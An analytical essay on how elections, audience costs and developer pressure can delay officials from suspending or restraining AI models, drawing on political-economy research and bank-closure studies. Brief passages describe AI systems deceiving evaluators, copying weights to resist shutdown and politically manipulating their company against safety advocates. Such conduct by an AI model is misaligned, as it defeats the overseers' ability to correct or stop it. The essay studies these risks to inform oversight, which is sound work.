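# How elections and public opinion can be used to resist decisions to restrain AI systems

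## The decision to restrain an AI system, and why an official may avoid it

An oversight decision is a decision by a public authority to permit, limit, suspend or end the development or use of an AI system. Most are small and attract little notice, but some are drastic, meaning that they cause large, immediate and visible losses, for example when a ministry suspends a model that millions of people use at work, or orders the company that trains it (the developer) to stop its training runs. Whoever makes a drastic decision, whether an elected politician, a political appointee or a career civil servant, also has to think about keeping their job. Elections and public opinion therefore affect which risks an official is willing to act on, and anyone who wants a system left running has a reason to try to influence them.

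Five weeks before a national election, the politically appointed head of a technology department might learn from her staff that a model with several hundred million users can plan attacks on power grids, and that outsiders can get past its safeguards. Her staff estimate a 15% chance of disaster if the model stays available, but the developer disputes the finding. If she suspends the model, clinics will lose their scheduling software the next day, small firms will lose their accounting tool, and the opposition will ask her why. If no disaster follows, nobody will be able to prove that the suspension prevented one. If she waits, by far the most likely outcome is that no disaster happens and she never has to explain her decision.

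*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparable emergency for the US government. A developer in a field that already serves more than 500 million users puts a new system to work on AI research. Tests show the system nearing the ability to deceive its overseers, and the evaluators doubt that they could tell if it were lying. The scenario does not include an election, and many of the proposed remedies, such as hotlines, auditors inside the companies and regular interviews with staff, would get the warning to officials sooner. These remedies address what the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* calls failures of detection. It separates these from failures of action, in which people knew the risk but the response was late, diluted or politically impossible. The Morris Worm of 1988, a self-replicating program that halted a tenth of the early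 internet within a day and without any alert, was a failure of detection. The department head has already been alerted, so the risk in her case is a failure of action.

### The measures, and who can order them

The mildest measure an official can take is to limit a service, for example by capping how much each user may ask of the model or having the developer release a new version only to a small group. Suspension takes a model offline, though it may return once the developer has fixed the fault. Withdrawal takes it off the market with no expectation that it will return. A ban on further training stops the developer from building the successor. These measures are listed roughly in order of severity for the developer, but voters would rank them differently. People who use the existing model lose nothing on the day a training ban begins, while the developer, its investors and the firms building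 its data centres lose a great deal. Withdrawal works only on a model that runs on servers somebody can identify. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once it has published them.

In the United States no federal statute sets out who may order which of these steps. The government has slowed a release by asking. An executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, yet the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts that later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the government's framework for reviewing models was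 still unpublished in October. To suspend models, the government has so far used export controls. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public rulemaking, and one such letter led Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June 2026. If Commerce never granted a licence, the model would in effect be withdrawn. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. It argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model, so it is unclear that the company has exported anything, and that the emergency economic powers presidents use for sanctions fit worse, because they exempt "informational materials". As for a ban on training, the Institute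 for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* concluded in 2024 that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Rep. Lieu's office announced, would give the government emergency authority to order shutdowns. California and New York have their own laws, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe as centred on transparency, with developers required to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

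European Union law sets out a series of steps for restraining an AI model. National authorities police most AI systems, but the European Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models and exercises it through its AI Office, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, then evaluate the model itself, and then request measures. Under the legal text, the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that the developer comply with its existing obligations, mitigate a "serious and substantiated" systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article's list of measures does not mention a halt to training. Before requesting measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises in that dialogue binding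 and close the matter there. The Commission's requests are backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### When society should act, and when the official will

A very simple model brings out the department head's difficulty. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster if nobody acts, *D* the damage it would do, and *S* the cost to society of a measure that would prevent it. Society does better by acting when the expected damage exceeds the cost:

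*pD* > *S*, or equivalently *p* > *S*/*D*.

The official has other quantities in front of her. The political cost of acting, *a*, is the support or career prospects she loses by taking drastic action. The blame for inaction, *b*, is what she loses if a disaster follows her failure to act. If she thinks only of her own position, she acts when

*pb* > *a*, or equivalently *p* > *a*/*b*.

Each ratio is an action threshold, the lowest probability of disaster at which acting is worthwhile. Damage and careers are measured in different units, but the units cancel within each ratio, so the two thresholds can be compared.

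Suppose that *D* = 100, *S* = 5, *b* = 20 and *a* = 6. Society should then act on any risk above 5%, but the official acts only on risks above 30%. The department head's 15% falls between these thresholds. Waiting gives society an expected loss of 15, compared with a certain loss of 5 from acting. Her own expected loss from waiting is only 3, compared with a certain loss of 6 from acting, so she waits. She need not be corrupt or badly informed to make this choice, because she loses *a* if she acts, whether or not the disaster would have happened, and loses *b* only if she waits and it happens.

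By the same arithmetic, an official may also restrain a system too readily. If the public is frightened and voters reward officials who look decisive, *a* might fall to 0.4, which lowers the official's threshold to 2%. She would then act on a 3% risk, imposing a loss of 5 on society to avert an expected loss of 3. If acting wins her more support than it loses, *a* is negative and she will act even when there is no risk. Her threshold matches society's only when *a*/*b* equals *S*/*D*. With *b* = 20, this requires *a* to be 1, and no political mechanism ensures that it is.

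*Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, says governments face a dilemma. Acting too early risks stifling innovation or fixing bad rules in place, while acting too late may mean the chance to govern has gone. With the numbers above, an official who ignores a risk of just under 30% avoids a loss of 5 but exposes society to an expected loss of nearly 30. An official who acts on a risk of just over 2% imposes a loss of 5 to avert an expected loss of about 2. Acting too late is the worse error here because *D* is so much larger than *S*. Readers who think AI disasters would be modest, or shutdowns ruinous, would use different numbers and might reach the opposite conclusion.

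A less arbitrary reason to worry that officials will act too late is that *D* has no obvious ceiling, whereas an official can lose her post only once. If *D* is ten times larger, society's threshold falls from 5% to 0.5%, but the official's stays at 30% because *b* cannot rise any further. The model therefore predicts the widest gap between the two thresholds for the largest disasters.

This calculation leaves out a good deal, starting with conscience. Officials care about the public as well as their careers. If the department head gave society's gains and losses the same weight as her own, on a common scale, she would act when *p*(*b* + *D*) > *a* + *S*, or when *p* is above 11/120, about 9%. In this example, conscience closes most of the gap but not all of it, and no such common scale really exists.

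This calculation also leaves out the law. A statute may deny her the power to act, however high *p* is, or it may require her to act, which lowers *a* because she can truthfully say that she had no choice. If the law permits action without requiring it, she may choose not to use a power even when the conditions for using it are met, which is known as forbearance. When it is doubtful that she has the power, as with the American powers, the risk of losing in court is a further reason not to act.

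The model also treats *p* as known. Suppose one adviser tells the department head that it is 10%, another says 40%, and she trusts them equally. She works with 25% and waits, even though society should act at either adviser's figure. She can't easily settle the matter by testing, because evaluators have no reliable way to turn an AI system's test scores into a level of risk.

The model also assumes that suspension removes all the risk. If it removed only half, because copies of the weights were already abroad, society's threshold would double to 10% and the official's to 60%, provided that voters blamed her for a disaster whether or not she had suspended the system.

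### Strategic pressure

Strategic pressure is conduct intended to change an oversight decision by changing the official's incentives or information rather than by making the system safer. In the model, another party can do this by raising *a*, lowering *b* or lowering the official's estimate of *p*.

A developer could raise the official's threshold for acting in three ways, none of which looks outrageous on its own. It could raise *a* by telling its users which official is about to take their software away and when she is next up for election. If that raises *a* from 6 to 9, her threshold goes from 30% to 45%. It could lower *b* by giving her somebody to share the blame with, such as an outside panel that has certified the model as safe. If that lowers *b* from 20 to 12, her threshold goes from 30% to 50%. It could also keep a worrying test result out of her briefing. If she then estimates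 the risk at half its true level, she will not act until the true risk passes 60%. Because these effects multiply, all three together raise her threshold to 75% on her own estimate, which corresponds to a true risk of 150%, so she never acts.

A rival developer that wanted the model suspended could push all three the other way.

Honest argument also changes what an official believes, and it is not always easy to distinguish from strategic pressure. A developer that hands over its full test results, including the bad ones, may well lower her estimate of *p*, and she should welcome that. If the same developer correctly warns her that clinics will lose their scheduling software, it gives her evidence about *S* that she can check. If it then buys advertisements with the same warning in the districts her party most fears losing, it gives her no new information about *S* and is trying to raise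 *a*. Every statement in the advertisements may be true, but the campaign is still strategic pressure because of its purpose, which is hard for an outsider to establish.

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, is slower than strategic pressure and changes officials' loyalties. A captured official would leave the model running even if she had nothing to lose by stopping it. Strategic pressure can succeed against an official who still wants to protect the public and would have done so in a quieter month.

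Technical resistance to shutdown matters once somebody has decided to switch an AI system off. The system might copy its weights to new servers, acquire its own computing power, or adapt to attempts to stop it. Strategic pressure works earlier, by influencing whether anyone gives the order. A single system could in principle do both. In a hypothetical planning scenario by Wasil and colleagues, an AI system can replicate and resist shutdown, and is also a "strong political operator" that helps its allies inside the company argue that they should hold power and that advocates of stronger safety measures should not be trusted.

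### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

So far, the department head has faced a single decision on a single evening. Waiting looks more attractive if she can always act next month on better evidence. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether she can. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that favours an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. He asks whether major governments could still stop further development if they came to believe it posed unacceptable risks, which is a narrower question than whether to halt. Malo Bourgon, who heads the institute, drew a similar distinction in testimony to Canadian legislators, reproduced by openparliament.ca. He described an off-switch as the technical, institutional and legal capability to impose strict limits if the political will existed, and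 said that it did not.

Barnett starts from a plan in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and let rivals verify all of it. People could keep using existing models that could neither cause a catastrophe nor help to build something that could. The plan concentrates on training because training is much easier to police than use. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, a government has to control every small cluster that could run it, and no one knows how to prove to another state that all the copies are gone.

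The timing of a ban affects how difficult it is politically as well as technically. If the ban comes before the dangerous model is trained, the public keeps the software it already has, whereas a later ban has to restrict the model's use.

Barnett then lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Rating by Barnett | Political and international losses | Technical losses |
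|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers' influence; states' refusal of verification; weak deterrence and enforcement | Subverted monitoring of chips |
| Difficult to reverse | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; training spread over many small clusters; failed limits on research |
| Almost impossible to reverse | None | More efficient algorithms; new methods of building AI; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, or the release of an autonomous one |

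Dependence on AI matters most for the department head. As AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the visible losses from restraint grow, and investors commit money on the assumption that progress will continue. People may come to rely on AI companions or believe a developer's promises of future cures. In the model, both *S* and *a* rise while she waits. Barnett acknowledges that the trend could reverse, since job losses and misuse may turn the public against AI, and he does not estimate which effect will be stronger.

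Barnett expects company leaders to lobby against restraint, perhaps using their own AI systems to persuade people, because they tend to believe in the upside of advanced AI and stand to gain from it. He counts developers' influence as reversible, since a government can in principle curb it later. But he also argues that this influence worsens public dependence on AI, which is hard to undo, and that dependence in turn worsens the consequences of developing or releasing a dangerous model, which are almost impossible to undo. If a government puts off dealing with lobbying because the damage is reversible, the lobbying may meanwhile contribute to damage that the government can't reverse.

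These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and he offers no measurements to support them. But the bottom row includes no political loss, which fits the American experience of 2026, when an administration that had rejected licensing was, within two weeks, using export controls to cut off access to particular models. Political will can evidently return quickly, but the technical losses would leave a government with no means of acting on it.

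Barnett advises acting early, because nobody can say where the points of no return lie and a government may recognise one only after passing it. Most of his recommendations are preparations, such as keeping track of chips and requiring developers to report what their systems can do. These cost far less than a shutdown, so an official needs less courage to adopt them. Restraining a system early is harder, because the evidence of danger is then at its thinnest and *p* is easiest to dispute. An official who needs to be 30% sure before she acts is unlikely to be the first to do so.

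## Audience costs: the price of a public threat that is not carried out

An official who expects to hesitate can try to commit herself beforehand. If she publicly announces that she will suspend any model that fails a particular test, she may lose voters' support if she goes back on her word. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the domestic political penalty a leader faces for making a public threat or commitment and then not keeping it. They developed the idea to explain military crises, and almost all the evidence for it concerns such crises.

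### Why a public threat is easier to believe

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. Suppose one country has invaded a neighbour, and the president of another threatens to send troops unless the invader leaves. The invader can't see how much the president cares, and the president would claim to care a lot even if he cared very little. But if he makes the threat in public, he will lose support at home by retreating. A president who was bluffing would be more reluctant to take that risk, so the public threat gives the invader some evidence that he is serious. Because he would now lose more by retreating, the president may also fight over something he would have let go before he made the threat.

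In Fearon's model, backing down hurts a leader more the longer the confrontation goes on. If the invader gives way early, the threat has worked without any fighting. If neither side gives way, both leaders may reach a point where war would hurt them less than retreat. Neither will then back down, even if each would have accepted a settlement at the start. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that democracies should therefore be able to signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies.

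### What the survey experiments found

Audience costs are hard to find in the historical record. Leaders who expect heavy punishment for an empty threat avoid making one, so the largest penalties seldom occur. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) used survey experiments instead. Respondents read that one country had invaded another. Some then read that the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to push the invader out and then did nothing. The United States sends no troops in either story, so any difference in the president's ratings must come from the threat. Tomz also randomly varied other details, including the invader's motives and how far the president escalated before backing down.

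The empty threat carried a penalty of 16 percentage points, and 72% of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. The penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions and grew with the level of escalation, as Fearon had assumed. In early 2023 other researchers repeated the experiment in seven democracies, from Brazil to Japan, with about three thousand attentive respondents in each. They found a penalty in every country, but on average it was about half as large as in the original.

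In Tomz's comparison, the president who backs down has both made a threat and broken it, while the one who stays out has done neither. Someone who dislikes talk of war might therefore disapprove of the president who backs down for the threat alone. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated an inconsistency cost, the penalty for not following through, from a belligerence cost, the penalty for having threatened force. To measure the two separately, an experiment must include a president who makes the threat and carries it out. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the traditional design may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the penalty varies considerably with the leader's constituency. The seven-country team also ran a version of this experiment. Hawkish respondents rewarded belligerence and doves punished it, so on average it made no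 difference.

Others doubt that the penalty has much to do with threats. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) attributes most of it to "incompetence costs", the public disapproval leaders face for failing to get the outcome their audience wanted. In the usual survey scenario, the invader keeps going after the president backs down, and respondents may be judging him for that outcome. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that existing research overestimates audience costs. If so, a minister who abandons a threat against an AI developer but still appears to get what she wanted might lose very little public support.

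A threat binds a leader only if backing down would hurt the leader more than carrying it out. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war. They ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

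### Excuses, and promises to stay out

Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), asked whether voters also punish a leader who breaks a promise to do nothing. Voters should do so if they value consistency for its own sake. Abraham Lincoln, for example, said in 1861 that there would be no invasion of the southern states, then sent an army into Virginia that summer. In the summer of 2014, the researchers showed one of six versions of Tomz's story to each of 2,226 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In some versions, the president explained his change of course by citing new information about American interests that military experts agreed with.

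| What the president said | What the president did | Approval, no reason given | Approval, new information cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| Would stay out | Sent troops ("backing in") | 41% | 51% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out ("backing out") | 29% | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |

Backing out lowered the president's approval by 22 points compared with staying out as promised. Backing in lowered it by 12 points compared with sending troops as threatened. These figures also allow a rough version of Kertzer and Brutger's subtraction. The president who threatened and followed through did about as well as the one who stayed out (53% against 51%), so on average this sample did not punish belligerence, and nearly the whole penalty was for inconsistency. The respondents were younger and better educated than Americans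 in general, and the story mentioned no deaths because the researchers left the consequences of using force unspecified. A real war would presumably have made following through less popular.

The right-hand column matters most for anyone who wants to get out of a commitment. When new information was the reason, the president who backed out had the highest approval of any group, 14 points above the one who had stayed out from the start. In an earlier experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), 39% approved of a justified retreat and 33% of never getting involved, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Levy and his colleagues later tested new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately, each reduced the penalty, and the intelligence reduced it slightly more.

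Leaders have other ways to limit public disapproval when they back down. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) found that respondents of both parties punished presidents for backing down, whether the story named Trump, Obama or nobody, but were more lenient when the president said that retreat served the national interest. Allee and Huth (2006) found that governments worried about the reaction at home to a negotiated settlement may prefer a ruling from an international court or arbitrator, which they can then blame. A minister might be able to blame an independent AI regulator in the same way.

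A government that has promised not to regulate AI and then restrains a model is backing in, as the US administration did in June 2026. On Levy's figures, backing in should carry a smaller audience cost than backing out of a threat, and a justification removes most of that cost. The researchers suggest two possible reasons for the difference. People may assume that a leader who reverses a promise to stay out has learned something new, and respondents were 8 points more likely to believe this of a president who backed in than of one who backed out. People may also hear a promise to stay out as applying only "at this time", whereas a threat specifies what would trigger it.

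So a promise not to regulate probably constrains an official less than it seems to. If a model turns out to be dangerous, she can say what her staff have found. But she may not have the experts' agreement, as the president in the story did. The developer will have its own experts, and some of the evidence may be too sensitive to publish. Investors who relied on the promise may also be less forgiving than the public.

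### The case against

Several scholars have looked for audience costs in real crises and found little evidence of them. Snyder and Borghard (2011) found hardly any in crises since 1945. They argued that leaders think it unwise to commit themselves clearly, and that voters care more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches an earlier speech. They also argued that voters care about the nation's honour whether or not anyone has made an explicit threat, and that authoritarian opponents do not interpret democratic threats as the theory requires. In the few cases where audience costs played a secondary part, the public was already hawkish before the leader said anything. Trachtenberg (2012) examined a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence of audience costs. Downes and Sechser (2012) tested Fearon's inference about democracies. They judged the existing datasets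 unsuitable, compiled their own record of military threats and their outcomes, and found that democracies' threats were no more effective than those of other states.

Defenders can reply that leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the small number of leaders punished for backing down is partly what the theory predicts. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) tries to allow for this by building leaders' expectations into a model of repeated crises and finding the audience costs that best fit the record of disputes. It gives estimates for 125 countries and uses them to test the old conjecture that democracies have higher audience costs. The estimates are reliable only if the model is right, and the model is built on the assumption that audience costs exist.

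The red line that Barack Obama drew over chemical weapons in Syria shows how hard it is to measure audience costs from a single case. After an attack near Damascus in August 2013, he asked Congress to authorize military action, but it did not. In Britain, David Cameron lost a vote on military action in the House of Commons by 285 to 272. Obama then accepted a Russian proposal under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Critics still cite the episode as a failure of nerve, but many voters had not wanted the strikes, and it is difficult to say how much support he lost because of the broken threat rather than the policy as a whole.

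The surveys give good evidence that people disapprove of an empty threat when a researcher describes one to them, but there is much less evidence that the prospect of disapproval determines what leaders do.

### Does the theory carry over to AI?

Nobody appears to have run an audience-cost experiment on an AI red line, so the case for applying the theory to AI depends on how similar AI red lines are to the threats that have been studied.

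Voters punish inconsistency on domestic policy as well as foreign policy. Gooch (2022), in *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and Backfire*, notes that politicians who change position tend to lose support, though a persuasive justification can make up for it. The penalty may still be smaller for a minister who regulates software, because most of Tomz's respondents who objected to inconsistency were worried about their country's reputation abroad. The nearest equivalent in AI is the regulator's reputation among developers, which few voters are likely to think about.

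Voters also have to be able to tell that a promise was broken. In the experiments, the president threatens to send troops if an invader takes a specific action, and the invader clearly takes it. AI rules are rarely that specific. The European Commission can restrict a model that poses a "serious and substantiated" systemic risk, but no published test score defines when a risk becomes serious. An official who decides to wait can therefore say, perhaps correctly, that the condition was never met.

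The public must then find out what happened. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs depend on a free press, because voters cannot otherwise learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded or failed. An invasion is on television within hours, but a model's score on a test of cyberattacks may be known to only a few dozen people, most of whom work for the developer or have signed confidentiality agreements. Baum and Potter (2013), in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, add that electoral institutions affect how much voters learn by influencing how many major parties a country has. An opposition party with a staff member who understands model evaluations might do more than a minister herself to make her threat credible.

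The largest difference from a military threat is that the target may be domestic. An AI developer's workers and users, unlike an invading army, may vote in the country making the threat. They may then be part of the audience that is supposed to punish the minister for backing down, though many of them would rather she did. They may also resent the threat itself, which would make Kertzer and Brutger's belligerence cost matter more than it does in a distant war. The developer can address this audience more easily than most foreign adversaries could. For an appointed official, the audience that matters may be smaller, perhaps only the president who can dismiss her.

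The developer must also take the threat seriously. Kertzer and two colleagues presented hypothetical crises to members of the Israeli parliament and found that commitments of this kind made a leader look more resolved, though how much depended on each member's outlook on foreign policy. In later work, he and others found that groups revise their first impressions of an opponent less than individuals do. If company boards behave the same way, a board that decides early that the government is bluffing may give little weight to an announcement.

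Finally, officials respond to the penalty they expect, which may differ from the one voters would impose. Kertzer and other colleagues (2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy professionals and 13,687 members of the public, and found that the professionals systematically misjudged what the public thought. An official could keep a foolish promise because she wrongly expects voters to punish her for breaking it, or break a sound one because she wrongly thinks they aren't paying attention.

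### A red line, a disputed score and an offer to fix it

Suppose a minister announces that she will suspend any model that completes more than 20% of the tasks in a government test of attacks on power grids. Months later, a widely used model completes 22%. The testers report a margin of error of three percentage points either way, and the developer's own run of the test gives 18%. The minister's staff estimate a 15% risk of disaster if nobody acts.

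The earlier threshold model needs only one addition. Let *c* be the audience cost, which she pays for certain if she fails to act once the model has crossed the line. She now acts when

*pb* + *c* > *a*, or equivalently *p* > (*a* − *c*)/*b*.

With the earlier figures (6 for the political cost of acting and 20 for the blame for inaction), she would have acted only once the risk reached 30%. An audience cost of 4 lowers that threshold to 10%, so she suspends the model at a risk of 15%. This is the right decision, because society's threshold was 5%. The announcement may help most before the model is launched. A developer that expects her to wait has little reason to hold back a risky model, but if it expects a suspension, it may prefer to repair the fault and launch a month late.

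The disputed score weakens the commitment. If half of the voters who would have punished her come to think the model never crossed the line, *c* falls to 2, her threshold rises to 20%, and she waits. The developer can bring this about without persuading anyone that the model is safe, just by suggesting that a score of 22% might really be 19%, which is within the testers' margin of error.

Her announcement can also trap her. Suppose the grid operators repair the weakness the model was exploiting, and the risk drops to 3%. Society would now lose 5 from a suspension that averts an expected loss of 3. If *c* is 4, she can leave the model running. But if she has repeated her pledge in parliament and the opposition has put it on posters, *c* may have grown to 5.5, as Fearon's account of escalation suggests. Her threshold is then 2.5%, and she suspends the model even though she no longer thinks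 the danger justifies it. She could cite the repairs as new information, and the experiments suggest that voters would accept this if they believed her, but her opponents will say that she gave in to the company.

The developer now offers a filter that refuses requests about power grids. If the filter cuts the risk from 15% to 2%, the minister should accept it, since an expected loss of 2 is better than a certain loss of 5. If it cuts the risk only to 8%, she should still suspend the model. But it is in her own interest to accept either filter. She can say that her firmness forced the company to act and that the facts have changed. On Levy's evidence, this may remove the audience cost or even win her some support. Even with the weaker filter, her expected loss from a disaster is then 1.6, compared with 6 from a suspension. Voters can't easily tell a good filter from a poor one, and the new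 information that excuses her comes from the developer.

An official who anticipates this may prefer not to announce a line. If she says nothing and the model scores 22%, she waits, and her expected loss is 3. If she has announced a line, with *c* at 4, she loses nothing when the developer complies, but when it doesn't, she has to suspend the model and loses 6. Announcing is therefore worthwhile for her only if she thinks the chance of compliance is above one-half. If she also loses 1 because users and investors dislike the threat itself, that chance must be above two-thirds. Society would want the line even if the developer were certain to ignore it, because it would lose 5 from the resulting suspension, compared with an expected 15 from inaction.

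She could instead tell the developer privately what she won't accept. This avoids the quarrel with its users and leaves both sides room to settle. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005) showed in a formal model that when two negotiators both make public demands, they can end up committed to incompatible positions, leaving both worse off than if neither had made demands in public. A minister who has promised a suspension on television and a chief executive who has promised investors that there won't be one are in much the same position.

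But a private threat binds her very little, because she can drop it without any voter finding out. The developer knows this, so it has to judge the threat by what she would want to do anyway, which at a 15% risk is to wait. If the developer published the threat, it could stir up its users against her, but it would also give her a public commitment to defend. Officials can also avoid blame for ignoring a standard if it is secret. As long as the US government's framework for reviewing models is unpublished, voters can't tell whether an official has declined to apply it.

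## Election dates: why the same risk is treated differently at different times

An official can decide whether to announce a red line, but she has little say over when a warning reaches her. The department head in the opening example got the warning about her model five weeks before a national election. If her staff had brought her the same 15% estimate three years earlier, the danger to the public would have been the same, but voters would have had three years to get used to a suspension or forget it. Economists have studied this kind of timing for half a century, mostly in budgets, banking and trade.

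### The political business cycle

William Nordhaus gave the idea its standard form in *The Political Business Cycle* (1975). He modelled a government that wants re-election and voters who judge it mainly on recent conditions. The government can lower unemployment for a while by stimulating the economy, but this raises inflation, much of it after a delay. Its best strategy is to accept high unemployment just after an election, which brings inflation down while voters still have years to forget the unemployment. It then stimulates the economy as the next election approaches, and much of the resulting inflation arrives in the new term.

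This account requires voters to be fooled in the same way every few years. Kenneth Rogoff, first with Anne Sibert (1988) and then alone (1990), showed that a cycle can arise even if voters are rational, so long as they are poorly informed. In Rogoff's version, voters know that governments spend before elections, but they can't yet see how competent the current government is. A competent government can provide more services for the same money, so before the vote it spends heavily on services people notice, up to a level that a less competent government would find too costly to match. Voters are right to take this spending as a sign of competence, but it still distorts the budget by drawing money away from investments whose benefits come later.

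Either account could explain why the department head waits. If voters are forgetful, a suspension loses her more votes in the last weeks of a term than in the first. If they are rational but poorly informed, they may infer from a suspension that her department let a dangerous model reach millions of people, and waiting keeps that news from them until they have voted. Requiring her to publish test results as they arrive would do much less about forgetfulness than about poor information. Poorly informed voters would learn of the danger whether or not she acted, so she would gain less by waiting.

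### Regulators who wait until after the vote

Closing a failing bank is probably more like suspending an AI model than any other decision economists have studied closely. Shareholders, staff and small borrowers lose immediately, while the benefit of closing early, a smaller final bill, is split among many taxpayers. The regulator may know for months that the bank is in trouble.

Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, followed 164 large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s, drawn from the ten largest banks in each country. Forty of them failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its licence before an election than after one, allowing for the state of the economy, the health of each bank and lasting differences between countries. Liu and Ngo (2014), who looked for the same pattern in the United States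 in *Elections, political competition and bank failure*, put the fall that Brown and Dinç found at about 70% in the year before an election.

American elections for governor are useful for testing whether officials delay bank closures before a vote, because state law fixes the dates years ahead and the dates differ between states. A government that can choose its election date, as a governor cannot, might call a vote when the banks look healthy, and fewer banks would then fail before elections even if nobody had delayed a closure. Liu and Ngo used quarterly accounts from 22,230 commercial banks between 1976 and 2010, of which 1,966 failed. They compared banks of similar size, capital, profits and bad loans, and allowed for differences between states and years.

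State-chartered banks, whose regulators answer to state politicians, were about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for governor. This estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. For all banks, the drop was about 35%, and the evidence was stronger. Other statistical methods gave drops of 20% to 65%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

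Liu and Ngo also checked banks with federal charters, whose closure a governor does not control. They estimated a fall of about 38%, close to the figure for state banks, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The check therefore doesn't show that federal regulators ignored the elections.

Better evidence that governors were responsible comes from an earlier period. Del Angel and Richardson (2022), in *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability*, studied the years from 1902 to 1929, when most states, at different times, moved the decision to close a bank from judges to officials whom the governor could dismiss at will. After the change, regulators put off closures during campaigns for governor, and in a third of the elections where they had the chance, they closed no banks. Del Angel and Richardson found no such drop in closures where judges still decided, during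 campaigns for other offices, or among nationally chartered banks.

Officials can avoid closing a bank by rescuing it as well as by delaying. Liu and Ngo counted 154 outright closures in the 12 months before elections for governor and 339 in the 12 months after, excluding the two big banking crises in their records. Rescues, in which the federal deposit insurer helped a bank or its buyer and the bank kept its charter, fell from 82 before elections to 47 after. These raw counts don't include the controls, but they suggest that some banks were rescued because an election was near. An AI regulator might likewise accept a developer's patch instead of ordering a suspension when an election is near.

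German politicians behaved differently when their own voters would have to pay for a rescue. *The Political Economy of Bank Bailouts*, by Thomas Kick, Vikrant Vig and their co-authors, examined savings banks that either local politicians or a regional association could rescue. Banks got into distress equally often throughout the electoral cycle, but local politicians were 30% less likely to put taxpayers' money into a distressed bank in the year before an election. In America, an insurance fund paid for the rescues, and few voters would have noticed the cost. In both countries, politicians avoided the option that would look worst to voters at the time.

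The pattern is clearer in some places than in others. *The politics of bank failures in Russia* (Fungáčová, Karas and colleagues, 2022) uses monthly records of more than 1,400 Russian banks, over 700 of which failed. Failures were rarer in the year before presidential elections, but the drop was no larger for the banks whose failure would have hurt the government most, and the researchers call their evidence mixed. *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation* (Müller, 2019) examines rules that protect the whole financial system, across 221 elections in 58 countries. During credit booms, governments were less likely to tighten limits on mortgages and consumer credit before an election, especially when the result was uncertain. Liu and Ngo, by contrast, found no significant effect of a close race. Almost all of the election effect they found came from states where the governor's party held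 both houses of the legislature, perhaps because nobody else could object.

Legislators change their behaviour too. *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, 2014) examines 29 votes in the US Congress on freer trade, a policy whose losers tend to know that it hurts them. Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of them face election every two years, so the same bill reaches some senators just before an election and others just after one. Senators in the last two years of their terms were about 8 percentage points less likely to vote for a bill than those in their first two; the average predicted support was 84%. Individual senators also changed how they voted as their terms went on. Hillary Clinton, for example, backed four trade bills in the first four years of her first term and opposed two in the last two years. The date of the next election made no difference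 to how senators voted if they were retiring or held very safe seats. All but one of the reforms passed, however, so the effect on individual votes seldom changed the outcome.

### Voters reward relief more than preparedness

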